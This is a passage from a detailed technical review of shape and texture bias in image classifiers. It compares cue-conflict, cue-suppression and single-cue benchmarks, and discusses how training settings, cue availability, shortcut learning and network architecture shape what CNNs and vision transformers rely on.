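| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape. They suggest that the networks in the original experiment may have been following local shape in the "textures". The modern ResNet-50 has the same design as the basic one but kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so networks with this design do not always depend so heavily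 on local shape.

CLIP scored closest to people, within about three percentage points in every column. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes a network rely more on the meaning of a picture and less on its surface details. That may be so, but DeiT got nearly as close without captions (73.0% with disrupted local shape, against 75.8% for CLIP and 76.3% for people). CLIP and people could also have similar scores but fail on different images.

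One result in the table fits the older view better. Eleven of the twelve networks tested, all but a version of EfficientNet, lost more accuracy from the bilateral filter than from the 3 × 3 shuffle. People lost slightly more from the shuffle. So if "shape" means global shape, as it did for Baker and colleagues, these networks depend slightly more on texture than on shape, at least with these alterations. The case against texture bias depends on the second column, and therefore on counting local shape as shape.

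### How solid is the local-shape result?

The 6 × 6 shuffle scrambles global shape too, so the second column measures the combined loss of both kinds of shape. The shuffle also adds straight seams that don't exist in normal photographs. To test the effect of the seams, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on photographs without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the lines account for a large part of the drop in score, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%, so most of its drop came from the shuffling itself.

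The choice of photographs could also matter, because Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these may not be typical. When they repeated the test across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 24% of its accuracy with disrupted local shape and 62% with weakened texture. Texture mattered much more here than the 80% in the table suggests, but disrupting local shape still did more harm than weakening texture in 88% of the classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web. Bath towel and stingray were among those that depended unusually heavily on texture.

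The 50% threshold lowers networks' scores when they give the right category the highest probability, but less than 50%. Under the usual rule, which takes the category with the highest probability as the answer, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% instead of 28% with disrupted local shape, and 84% instead of 80% with weakened texture. Disrupting local shape still hurt its performance much more than weakening texture.

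A harder problem is that the two alterations may differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much shape and texture remained in the altered images, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the shape score to 0.18, while the bilateral filter reduced the texture score only to 0.52. If the filter leaves half of the texture in place, a network that relies heavily on texture might still do well. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken cues without eliminating them.

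### Aerial and medical images

The order of the cues also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five sets of aerial and satellite images and five sets of medical images, and applied the same kinds of alteration. These sets have different numbers of classes, so they rescaled the scores to take account of guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

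With five classes, guessing gives 20% accuracy. A network whose accuracy drops from 80% to 50% therefore keeps (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 50% of its above-chance accuracy.

Texture mattered most for the aerial and satellite images, where weakening it caused substantial losses in all five sets. This makes sense because many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are textures when seen from above. In the medical images, the largest common factor was colour, which helps distinguish stained tissues and skin conditions. Chest X-rays were the exception, since they have no colour to remove. Weakening texture caused moderate losses for tissue sections and blood cells, but only small ones for retinas and skin.

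All these networks had the same design, so the differences must come largely from the images and labels. These differences also limit how widely the claim in the paper's title applies. A CNN trained on satellite images can depend heavily on texture because texture identifies the class.

### Are both cues visible in the first place?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise both cues in the original cue-conflict images. They asked 22 people to name the shape class and the texture class of each image. The answers were right 78% of the time for shape but only 42% for texture. In some images, though, the shape is harder to recognise than the texture. For example, in an image of a keyboard with elephant skin, the keyboard is almost invisible.

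In the original experiment, people may have named the shape so often partly because they couldn't make out the texture. Geirhos and colleagues checked that people could recognise the texture photographs, but not that they could still recognise the textures after style transfer.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether each style-transfer cue carries only shape or only texture. They compared how well networks recognised each class from these cues with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings. If the shape half of a cue-conflict image carried shape, success with it should correlate with success on both. It correlated only with success on the edge drawings, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than overall form. Success with the texture half also correlated somewhat with success on the edge drawings, which suggests that the texture half contained some shape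 information. That supports Burgert and colleagues' first objection.

Their other two criticisms concern the scoring. One, described earlier, is that the shape-bias ratio is the same 80% for a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% as for one that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

The other scoring problem is the restriction to 16 categories. If a network's top three predictions for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the original method records "cat", because rabbit isn't one of the 16. This inflated the number of answers that count as correct, but it didn't create the texture bias. In Kim and colleagues' figures, removing the restriction only lowered ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to a little under 20%.

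### One cue per image

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images, so the two cues never compete. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, clock and iPod, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as cheetah, strawberry and brain coral, by texture. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts small patches from inside the object and rearranges them. In a test, 66 people answered correctly 99% of the time for the shape images and 87% for the texture images.

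A network chooses among all the ImageNet classes, and its score depends on where the correct label comes in its ranking. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. The average of these values is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. If a network ranks the correct label 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th on four shape images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44. If the ranks on four texture images are 1, 1, 2 and 10, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.65. Kim and colleagues still compute a preference, which here is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.65) = 40% for shape, but they also report the two sensitivities, which distinguish a network that is poor at both cues from one that is good at both.

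| | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The BagNets serve as a check because they are limited to small squares of the image. As expected, they scored well on texture and badly on shape. Among the CNNs, those with larger receptive fields tended to have higher shape sensitivity and lower texture sensitivity. Swin and CMT, transformers that build up from nearby patches to the whole image, both did better on shape than the plain ViT. The three transformers had received richer training than the CNNs, so the table doesn't show that a transformer's design is better for shape. For that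 reason, Kim and colleagues compare networks only within each family.

ResNet-50's shape and texture scores are almost equal on the new benchmark, whereas its texture bias on cue-conflict images is 78%. The near-equal scores mean that ResNet-50 can recognise well-chosen shapes about as well as well-chosen textures. They can't show how it would weigh shape against texture in the same object, because the shape score comes from hourglasses and the texture score from cheetahs. Kim and colleagues chose those categories because one cue identifies each of them clearly. When they used categories without such a distinctive cue, the measured preferences became mixed and mostly lost statistical significance.

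The selection probably also helps explain why VGG-19 reached a shape sensitivity of 0.61 here, even though its top five labels included the right one for only 2 of Baker and colleagues' 40 outline drawings. The white contours include details inside the object, so a model could score high without using global shape.

To check the benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape, and on their images all four did. The methods of Tartaglini and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues instead showed either no clear change or a move towards texture after training designed to promote shape. Kim and colleagues count this against the two methods. That criticism is fair only if the training does what its designers intended, and a benchmark should be able to reveal when it doesn't.

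### How much did each alteration destroy?

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling pieces of the image may have reduced accuracy more than filtering in Burgert and colleagues' experiment because it destroyed more of the information that separates one category from another. The larger drop would then not show which cue the classifiers relied on, just as their failure on a photograph painted entirely black would not.

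Measuring the change in pixels or edges doesn't reliably show how much shape information an image has lost. Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, which didn't change what it showed. The shape measures that Burgert and colleagues had used still dropped sharply, because they compare edges position by position.

Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements that doesn't come from a neural network. The measurements record how much fine, medium and coarse detail there is in each colour channel, in the whole image and in 20 smaller regions. A statistical method called linear discriminant analysis then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered images. In that space,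 Jiang and colleagues compute

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The between-class scatter $S_B$ is large when the category averages are far apart, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ is large when images of the same category are spread out. $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ratio for the original images, and $J_{\text{cond}}$ is the ratio for the altered ones.

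In a small example, two cat images score 1 and 3 on a single measurement, and two dog images score 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8, each 3 away from the overall average of 5, so $S_B = 4 \times 3^2 = 36$. Each image is 1 away from its own category's average, so $S_W = 4$ and $J = 36/4 = 9$. After blurring, the cats score 2 and 4 and the dogs 6 and 8. The category averages are now 2 away from the overall average, so $S_B = 4 \times 2^2 = 16$. $S_W$ is still 4, so $J = 16/4 = 4$. The SDI is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, so the blur removed 56% of the separation.

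Jiang and colleagues used Burgert and colleagues' method to build their own set of 800 photographs. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They applied both at many strengths and compared the effects on accuracy where the SDI was similar. All five CNNs lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, with these alterations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

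### Does the reply hold up?

The criticism that the alterations do unequal damage is sound, but the new result doesn't come from the SDI alone. Jiang and colleagues first compared the alterations at one typical strength each, before matching them by SDI. The table gives the retained accuracy.

| | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
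| Inception-v3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Four of the five networks already lost more to blur. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% after the texture alteration and 28% after the local-shape alteration, so most of the reversal seems to come from using different alterations. Jiang and colleagues reasonably dropped the patch shuffle because it creates seams and mixes pieces of object and background, but this means they didn't show that the original comparison would come out differently at equal SDI.

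The new pair of alterations also doesn't fully separate shape from texture. Blur softens contours as well as texture. By one of Jiang and colleagues' measures, which compares brightness changes before and after blurring, the typical blur preserved only 57% of shape, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to lost shape. Grid distortion bends an eye or a wheel but usually leaves its parts connected, so it may damage local shape much less than cutting the image into 36 pieces does. Burgert and colleagues had found that local shape mattered most.

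The SDI's handcrafted measurements may also miss information that a person or a CNN would use. If they miss much of what blur destroys, then blur and distortion at the same SDI are not equally harmful, and the comparison is biased towards the texture conclusion. Missing more of what distortion destroys would bias it the other way. Jiang and colleagues tried three other ways of measuring the separation between categories and found broadly similar trends, but a different distance formula can't make up for measurements that leave out the relevant features.

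The small number of images adds to the uncertainty. The analysis starts with up to 512 combined measurements for only 800 photographs, and it computes $J_{\text{clean}}$ on the same photographs it used to find the best separation. It can therefore separate the categories partly by quirks of those photographs, and the SDI might then count the loss of these quirks as a loss of category information. Testing the separation on a second set of photographs would show how large this effect is.

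The five ViTs generally kept more accuracy than the CNNs, especially under strong alterations. One of them, DeiT3, kept 93% of its accuracy under the typical blur and 85% under the distortion. Jiang and colleagues used brain scans to compare the networks' features with activity in people's visual cortex, but they didn't ask people to name the blurred and distorted photographs. People might also lose more accuracy to blur than to distortion at the same SDI, in which case the greater loss from blur would be a property of the images rather than of CNNs.

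### Which claims really conflict?

The methods answer three questions, and the same ResNet-50 design gives a different-looking answer to each.

| Method | What it measures | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | Preference: which cue decides when the two disagree | Texture in 78% of the answers that match a cue |
| Cue suppression | Reliance: how far accuracy falls when one cue is weaker | Keeps 80% with weakened texture, 83% with disrupted global shape and 28% with disrupted local shape |
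| One cue per image | Sensitivity: how well one cue identifies the class on its own | 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture |

Preferring a cue doesn't necessarily mean relying on it. People named the shape in 96% of decisive answers to the cue-conflict images, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted global shape. They can evidently manage with other cues when shape is damaged. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the same shuffle, although it prefers texture.

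A simplified example illustrates Jiang and colleagues' point that a network could prefer texture and still lose more accuracy when shape disappears. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph texture gives the correct class 3 points and shape gives it 2, and that the network needs 3.5 points to name the class. In a cue-conflict image, the texture class gets 3 points and the shape class 2, so the network favors texture. A mild filter that removes a third of the texture from the ordinary photograph leaves 2 + 2 = 4 points, and the network is still right. A shuffle that removes all the shape leaves 3 points, and the network fails. An experimenter would conclude that the network relies on shape, even though texture carries more weight, because the shuffle was a stronger alteration than the filter.

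The original finding that CNNs follow texture in cue-conflict images is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that ordinary recognition suffers most when local shape is broken up. It is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 recognises distinctive shapes and textures about equally well. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) also attributes much of the disagreement to methods, but maintains that CNNs are biased towards texture.

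Researchers disagree about what the networks were following in the original images. Geirhos and colleagues call it texture, while Burgert and colleagues suspect local shape. Kim and colleagues' evidence of leakage makes local shape a more plausible explanation for textures made of bottles or clocks. That explanation is harder to apply to elephant skin, which has few object parts to recognise.

The clearest contradiction is between Burgert and colleagues, who say that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on shape, and Jiang and colleagues, who say that they rely more on texture. Both claims are about reliance in ordinary photographs, so the contradiction can't be explained by one group measuring preference and the other reliance. Each group used a different pair of image alterations, and neither has shown that its two alterations remove equal amounts of useful information. A fairer test would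 apply all four alterations to the same networks and people, and match the alterations' strength by more than one measure of category information.

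## What makes a network rely on texture?

Researchers have proposed four main causes for standard ImageNet classifiers' preference for texture on the original cue-conflict images. First, small pieces of a photograph may be enough to classify it, so training never requires the network to use global shape. Second, common training settings may make shape a less dependable cue. Third, texture may be easier for a network to learn, even when shape is just as informative. Fourth, convolution itself may cause the preference because its filters are small. All four could be partly true, so the most useful experiments change one factor and keep the others fixed.

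### Classifying an image from small pieces

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a classifier can do without using the spatial arrangement of an image's parts. Their BagNets limit each unit to a small square of the image by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't take input from neighbouring positions. A BagNet gives every square a score for each class, averages the scores over all the squares and applies softmax to the averages.

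Suppose a BagNet had only two classes and divided a photograph of a leopard-print sofa into four squares:

| | Print | Print | Print | Wooden leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Sofa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Softmax turns averages of 4.5 and 3 into probabilities of 82% for the leopard and 18% for the sofa. The leg is strong evidence for a sofa, but the print covers three times as many squares. Moving the squares around would not change the averages. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

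Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, where the style of a random painting replaces each photograph's texture. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Width of the region a unit can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
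| 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Limiting a network to 33-pixel regions lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on ImageNet but by 30.1 on Stylized-ImageNet. A network can therefore do nearly as well on ImageNet without learning how distant parts fit together. The ordinary ResNet-50 evidently can use information from larger regions when the task requires it. However, painting styles also distort eyes, corners and other small parts, so the BagNets may have lost local shape as well as texture.

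BagNets used more than texture, even on ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge mapped which squares contributed most to each answer, and found much of the evidence along object edges and on animals' eyes and legs. The networks recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets thus show that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but those cues include local shape and things that aren't part of the object.

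Showing that a network can classify images this way doesn't prove that ordinary CNNs do, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between the two in several ways. In one test, they scrambled photographs with the Gram-matrix method, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The test favours VGG-16, because the method preserves features that this kind of network computes.

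Another test covered parts of an image. In a BagNet, the effects of covering distant parts add up. If covering a wheel lowers the bicycle score by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by 3. VGG-16 behaved much like this when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks followed this pattern less closely, so BagNets are a better model of VGG-16 than of them.

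### How training settings change the preference

If ImageNet allows networks to use texture but does not force them to, different training should be able to shift them towards shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2020).

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first asked whether shape is harder than texture for a CNN to learn. For one experiment, they made 3,250 Navon figures, each a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counted as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained some copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the large letter and others to name the small one. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn them. The researchers concluded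 that texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet, not from a built-in tendency of CNNs.

The experiment shows that CNNs can learn the overall form of a letter when the labels require it, but it can't show which cue they would use if both predicted the label, as in most photographs. The small letters are also an odd texture, since recognising one means recognising a local shape.

The rest of the study used ordinary ImageNet training and measured shape bias on Geirhos and colleagues' images. One possible cause of texture bias was random cropping, a standard way to add variety to the training images. The program cuts out a random part of each photograph, with an area between 8% and 100% of the original, and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. A square crop with 8% of the area is 28% as wide as a square original, so it may show the fur on a dog's flank but not the dog's outline. When Hermann,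 Chen and Kornblith used crops from the centre of the image instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also rose by 5 to 9 points in the other three CNNs they tested. But all four networks became less accurate on ImageNet, and ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

The researchers also altered the appearance of half the training images. Distorting the colours raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, blurring to 25.2% and adding noise to 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect, so extra variety alone doesn't explain the change. Colour distortion makes surface colour less reliable, and blur and noise make fine patterns harder to use. The effects added up when the researchers combined the methods. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

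| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops with at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
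| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network gave more than three times as many shape answers as the standard one, and about half as many texture answers. The share of answers that matched neither cue hardly changed, so the higher shape bias isn't just a result of the network failing to recognise textures. Colour distortion and blur together raised the shape bias by 11 points without reducing ImageNet accuracy, but the full set of changes lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points.

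ImageNet's labels might also push networks towards texture, because telling apart similarly shaped dog breeds requires attention to their coats. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used training methods that don't need labels. One method, SimCLR, trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. Another rotates a photograph and trains the network to predict the angle. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained the final layers on ImageNet's labels, so that the network could name objects.

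| How ResNet-50 learned its features | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Matching altered copies (Exemplar) | 14.4% |
| Labels | 21.9% |
| Telling how far an image is turned | 32.3% |
| Matching altered copies (SimCLR) | 37.0% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% |

The alterations made to SimCLR's training images seem to reduce texture bias more than the absence of labels does. A network that learned from labels, using the same altered images, had an even higher shape bias than SimCLR. The network trained on rotated images also had a higher shape bias than the one trained on labels, but mainly because it gave far fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), while giving about as many shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%).

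### Why an easy cue can win

Centre crops and altered colours each reduced texture bias but didn't eliminate it on their own. One explanation is that networks tend to settle on whichever useful cue is easiest to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and similar test images but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

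"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a simple example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every pixel, did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position. The training images contained no evidence that position was the wrong cue. A CNN's design would have prevented this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

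Texture differs from position in this example because it really is a property of the object. According to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, the mistake is to treat one sufficient property as the whole definition. They suggest that the usual training objective encourages this. The objective is to make the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, as small as possible, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The training signal to the correct class's score has the size

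$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}\right| = 1 - p$$

where $z$ is that score. If fur alone brings a leopard to 60%, the signal is 0.4, and learning the animal's outline could still reduce the loss noticeably. If fur alone brings it to 99%, the signal is only 0.01. The outline may be just as informative, but training now does little to make the network learn it.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, proposed that networks prefer cues that cover more pixels and vary less. They made artificial images from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class had its own pair of features, and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could use either one to identify the class. If one class contained a plus sign and another contained a blue circle, the class the network chose for a test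 image with both showed which feature it preferred.

The networks preferred the larger features, whether these were shapes, textures or colours. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. When the features were similar in size, they found no general preference for any of the three types. The networks also preferred the blue circle less when its hue varied, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, or when it was missing from some training images.

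They then applied the idea to the original cue-conflict images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of numbers are calculated from their shape-bias scores and the share of answers that matched either cue.

| Test images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 21.4% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 87.7% |
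| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 89.1% |

Smaller objects produced fewer texture answers. This may be because halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area. When Wolff and Wolff placed the objects on a landscape instead of plain white, the shape bias was 55.2%. As in Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment, the score depended on the test images as well as on the network.

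### Availability against predictivity

In artificial images, a researcher can control how easily a network can extract a cue and how often the cue points to the correct class. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity. A cue that points to the correct class nine times out of ten has a predictivity of 90%. Making a cue cover more of the image is one way to increase its availability.

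In the researchers' basic experiment, the input was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two cues. One cue was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the researchers made the second cue's contribution 64 times as large. Networks with hidden layers relied on the larger, less accurate cue more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks, which only weigh and add their inputs, showed little of it.

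Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also derived the effect mathematically for a simplified model of a very wide network with one hidden layer. The layer uses the same rule as the CNNs described earlier, which replaces negative sums with zero. Let $a_i$ be the size of cue $i$ in the input, and let $\mu_i$ measure how far apart the two classes are on that cue. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

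$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A cue with $a = 2$ and $\mu = 1$ is right 84% of the time, and one with $a = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$ is right 93% of the time. The products $a\mu$ are 2 and 1.5, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate cue. If $\mu$ for the second cue rose to 2.5, its product would be 2.5, and its greater accuracy would outweigh its smaller size. In a linear network, enlarging a cue does not create this bias.

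Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found the same thing with images. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square's colour was the better predictor. They also trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

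These experiments make availability a plausible explanation for texture bias, because fur or a print can cover most of an object. They don't prove that it is the cause in ImageNet, where texture may also be more predictive, as Khurshudov suggested for leopards' spots. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to make shape and texture equally predictive in realistic photographs and then vary their availability.

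### Is convolution to blame?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that a network's design had a fairly small effect on its preference for texture. They trained 16 CNNs with the same settings, and although the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, all of them favoured texture. Convolution is a plausible cause of a preference for local patterns, because a CNN's first filters cover only a few pixels, but replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention changed the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. However, each position in that network could attend only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so the experiment replaced one local operation with another and did not test the effect of letting distant parts interact directly.

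They also checked whether shape information survives inside the networks by freezing two ImageNet-trained CNNs and fitting a linear classifier to the output of a late convolutional stage, using the cue-conflict images. For AlexNet, the classifier identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Guessing would score 6.25%. Shape accuracy fell in later stages, including the step in ResNet-50 that averages each feature over all positions. So the convolutional layers retained much more shape information than the networks' answers reflected, though some of it may have been local shape.

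Kayyam nevertheless attributes texture bias to architecture in an ICML 2026 position paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*. Kayyam argues that small receptive fields favour local statistics and that pooling discards the exact positions that define global shape. If so, more data or altered images might change a CNN's answers without changing how it processes shape. Kayyam works for BrainChip, a chip company that could profit from demand for new kinds of network.

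To test the argument, Kayyam made images of 28 × 28 pixels with a striped square or a dotted circle, at random sizes and positions. There were 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images. During training, either the shape or the texture was enough to give the correct answer. The test had four conditions:

- Shape and texture matched, as in training.
- The textures were exchanged, so that shape and texture pointed to different answers.
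- The texture filled the whole image, leaving no object shape.
- The object kept its shape but had a neutral surface.

Kayyam trained a CNN, a ViT, a fully connected network and a sparse CNN, which suppresses some of its units' activity. The training used none of the image alterations that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith studied, and each result is an average over ten runs. All the networks were nearly perfect when shape and texture matched. When the two disagreed, accuracy measured by shape collapsed because the networks' answers followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

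The ViT and the fully connected network also showed that pattern, which weakens the claim that convolution causes reliance on texture. The fully connected network has no small filters, and Kayyam says that any reliance on texture in such a network must come from the data. A ViT processes small patches, which might give it some local bias, but this can't explain the fully connected network's result. Convolution could still strengthen the preference for texture. To show that it does, Kayyam would have to find a larger preference in the CNN than in an otherwise comparable network without convolution.

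The images themselves may explain much of the result. A square 14 pixels wide and a circle with the same width and centre differ only in about 42 pixels at the corners, whereas stripes and dots differ across the whole object. By Wolff and Wolff's account, a network should prefer the texture here whatever its design. The texture-only condition also favours texture, because the pattern fills the entire image. Kayyam filled the image to avoid revealing a shape, and acknowledges that removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse.

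The sparse CNN is better evidence that architecture matters. With the same data and training objective, it relied less on texture than the ordinary CNN and did substantially better both when shape and texture disagreed and when only shape was available. Kim and colleagues cite earlier papers, from 2023 and 2025, that linked sparse activity to shape bias. But the improvement disappeared in Kayyam's tests on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard sets of small images showing handwritten digits and clothing. Kayyam concludes that suppressing local activity isn't the same as representing global shape, and recommends other designs, including recurrent networks, which feed later results back into earlier processing. Recurrence alone hasn't solved the problem so far, since the recurrent network CORNet-R still favoured texture.

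Training results, however, show that convolution doesn't force a network to prefer texture. Different crops and alterations in training raised the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 design from 19.5% to 62.2%, and training on Stylized-ImageNet raised it even further. Kayyam's stronger objection is that a network can give the shape answer by recognising fragments. The BagNet comparison shows that ResNet-50 uses regions wider than 33 pixels on Stylized-ImageNet, but 33 pixels is only about a seventh of the image's width, so the network could be using larger fragments without representing the whole object.

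## How often do unusual textures and materials cause errors?

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows, but not how often a classifier would fail on a whole, solid object with an unexpected surface. Measuring that requires pairs of images in which only the surface differs. Such pairs are hard to photograph because the same object is rarely available in both its usual material and an unusual one, such as a teapot in china and in crocodile skin. Most of the evidence therefore comes from computer graphics and image generators.

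### Household objects in animal skins

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, used the 3D graphics program Blender to make realistic images of everyday objects, including a mug, a hammer, a teapot and a banana, covered in animal skins. They gave each object seven skins in turn: cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger and zebra. They report using eight objects, for 56 combinations, but list ten in a footnote. They placed the objects in a virtual studio, varied the pose and camera position while keeping the background the same, and had an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 classify the images.

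Each of the seven new skins reduced accuracy by 90–95% on images that the network had named correctly with the original surface. The network's answers usually fitted the skin better than the object. The pitcher was an exception, as the network most often called it a "vase", which is wrong but fits the shape. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases come in so many patterns that the network had to learn their shape. Baker and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for VGG-19's results with man-made objects.

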